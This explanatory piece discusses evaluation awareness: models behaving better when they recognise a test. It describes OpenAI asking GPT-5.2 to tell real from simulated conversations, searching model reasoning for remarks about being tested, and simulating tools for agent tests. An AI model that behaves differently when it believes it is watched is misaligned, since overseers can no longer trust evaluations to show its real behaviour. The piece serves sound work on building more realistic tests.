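A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose it recognises 95% of test conversations and always behaves well in those. If it passes 3,000 tests, only about 150 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2% on its failure rate in ordinary use, instead of 0.1%. If it recognised every test, passing them all would provide no evidence about its ordinary behaviour.

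To measure how realistic its tests look to a model, OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. The model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of those from traditional tests built mainly from artificial examples. OpenAI also searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested or monitored, and found such remarks about as often in simulated conversations as in real ones.

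The traditional tests it names are programming tasks, whereas the real conversations came from ChatGPT, so the difference in subject may explain part of the gap. A model that can identify a test when asked may also not do so unprompted, or may not change its behaviour if it does. The close match between real and simulated conversations is better evidence because both contain the same sort of requests.

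Agents are harder to test realistically, since a replayed task may depend on files or websites that have changed. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools, with access to the original files and records of earlier tool responses. A third model then compares simulated and real runs to identify the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitating model lacked this extra information, and 49.5% when it had it, close to the 50% expected by chance.

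Outside testers can't easily do the same because, as OpenAI notes, companies usually can't share private conversations with them. When OpenAI started from a public collection of chats instead, its average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts were still accurate enough to be useful.

Developers still have to write difficult tests for failures too rare to appear in replayed conversations, and models recognise artificial tests most easily. OpenAI takes many of its difficult prompts from real traffic, which should make them harder to recognise as tests, but real traffic can't supply prompts for failures that have not happened yet.
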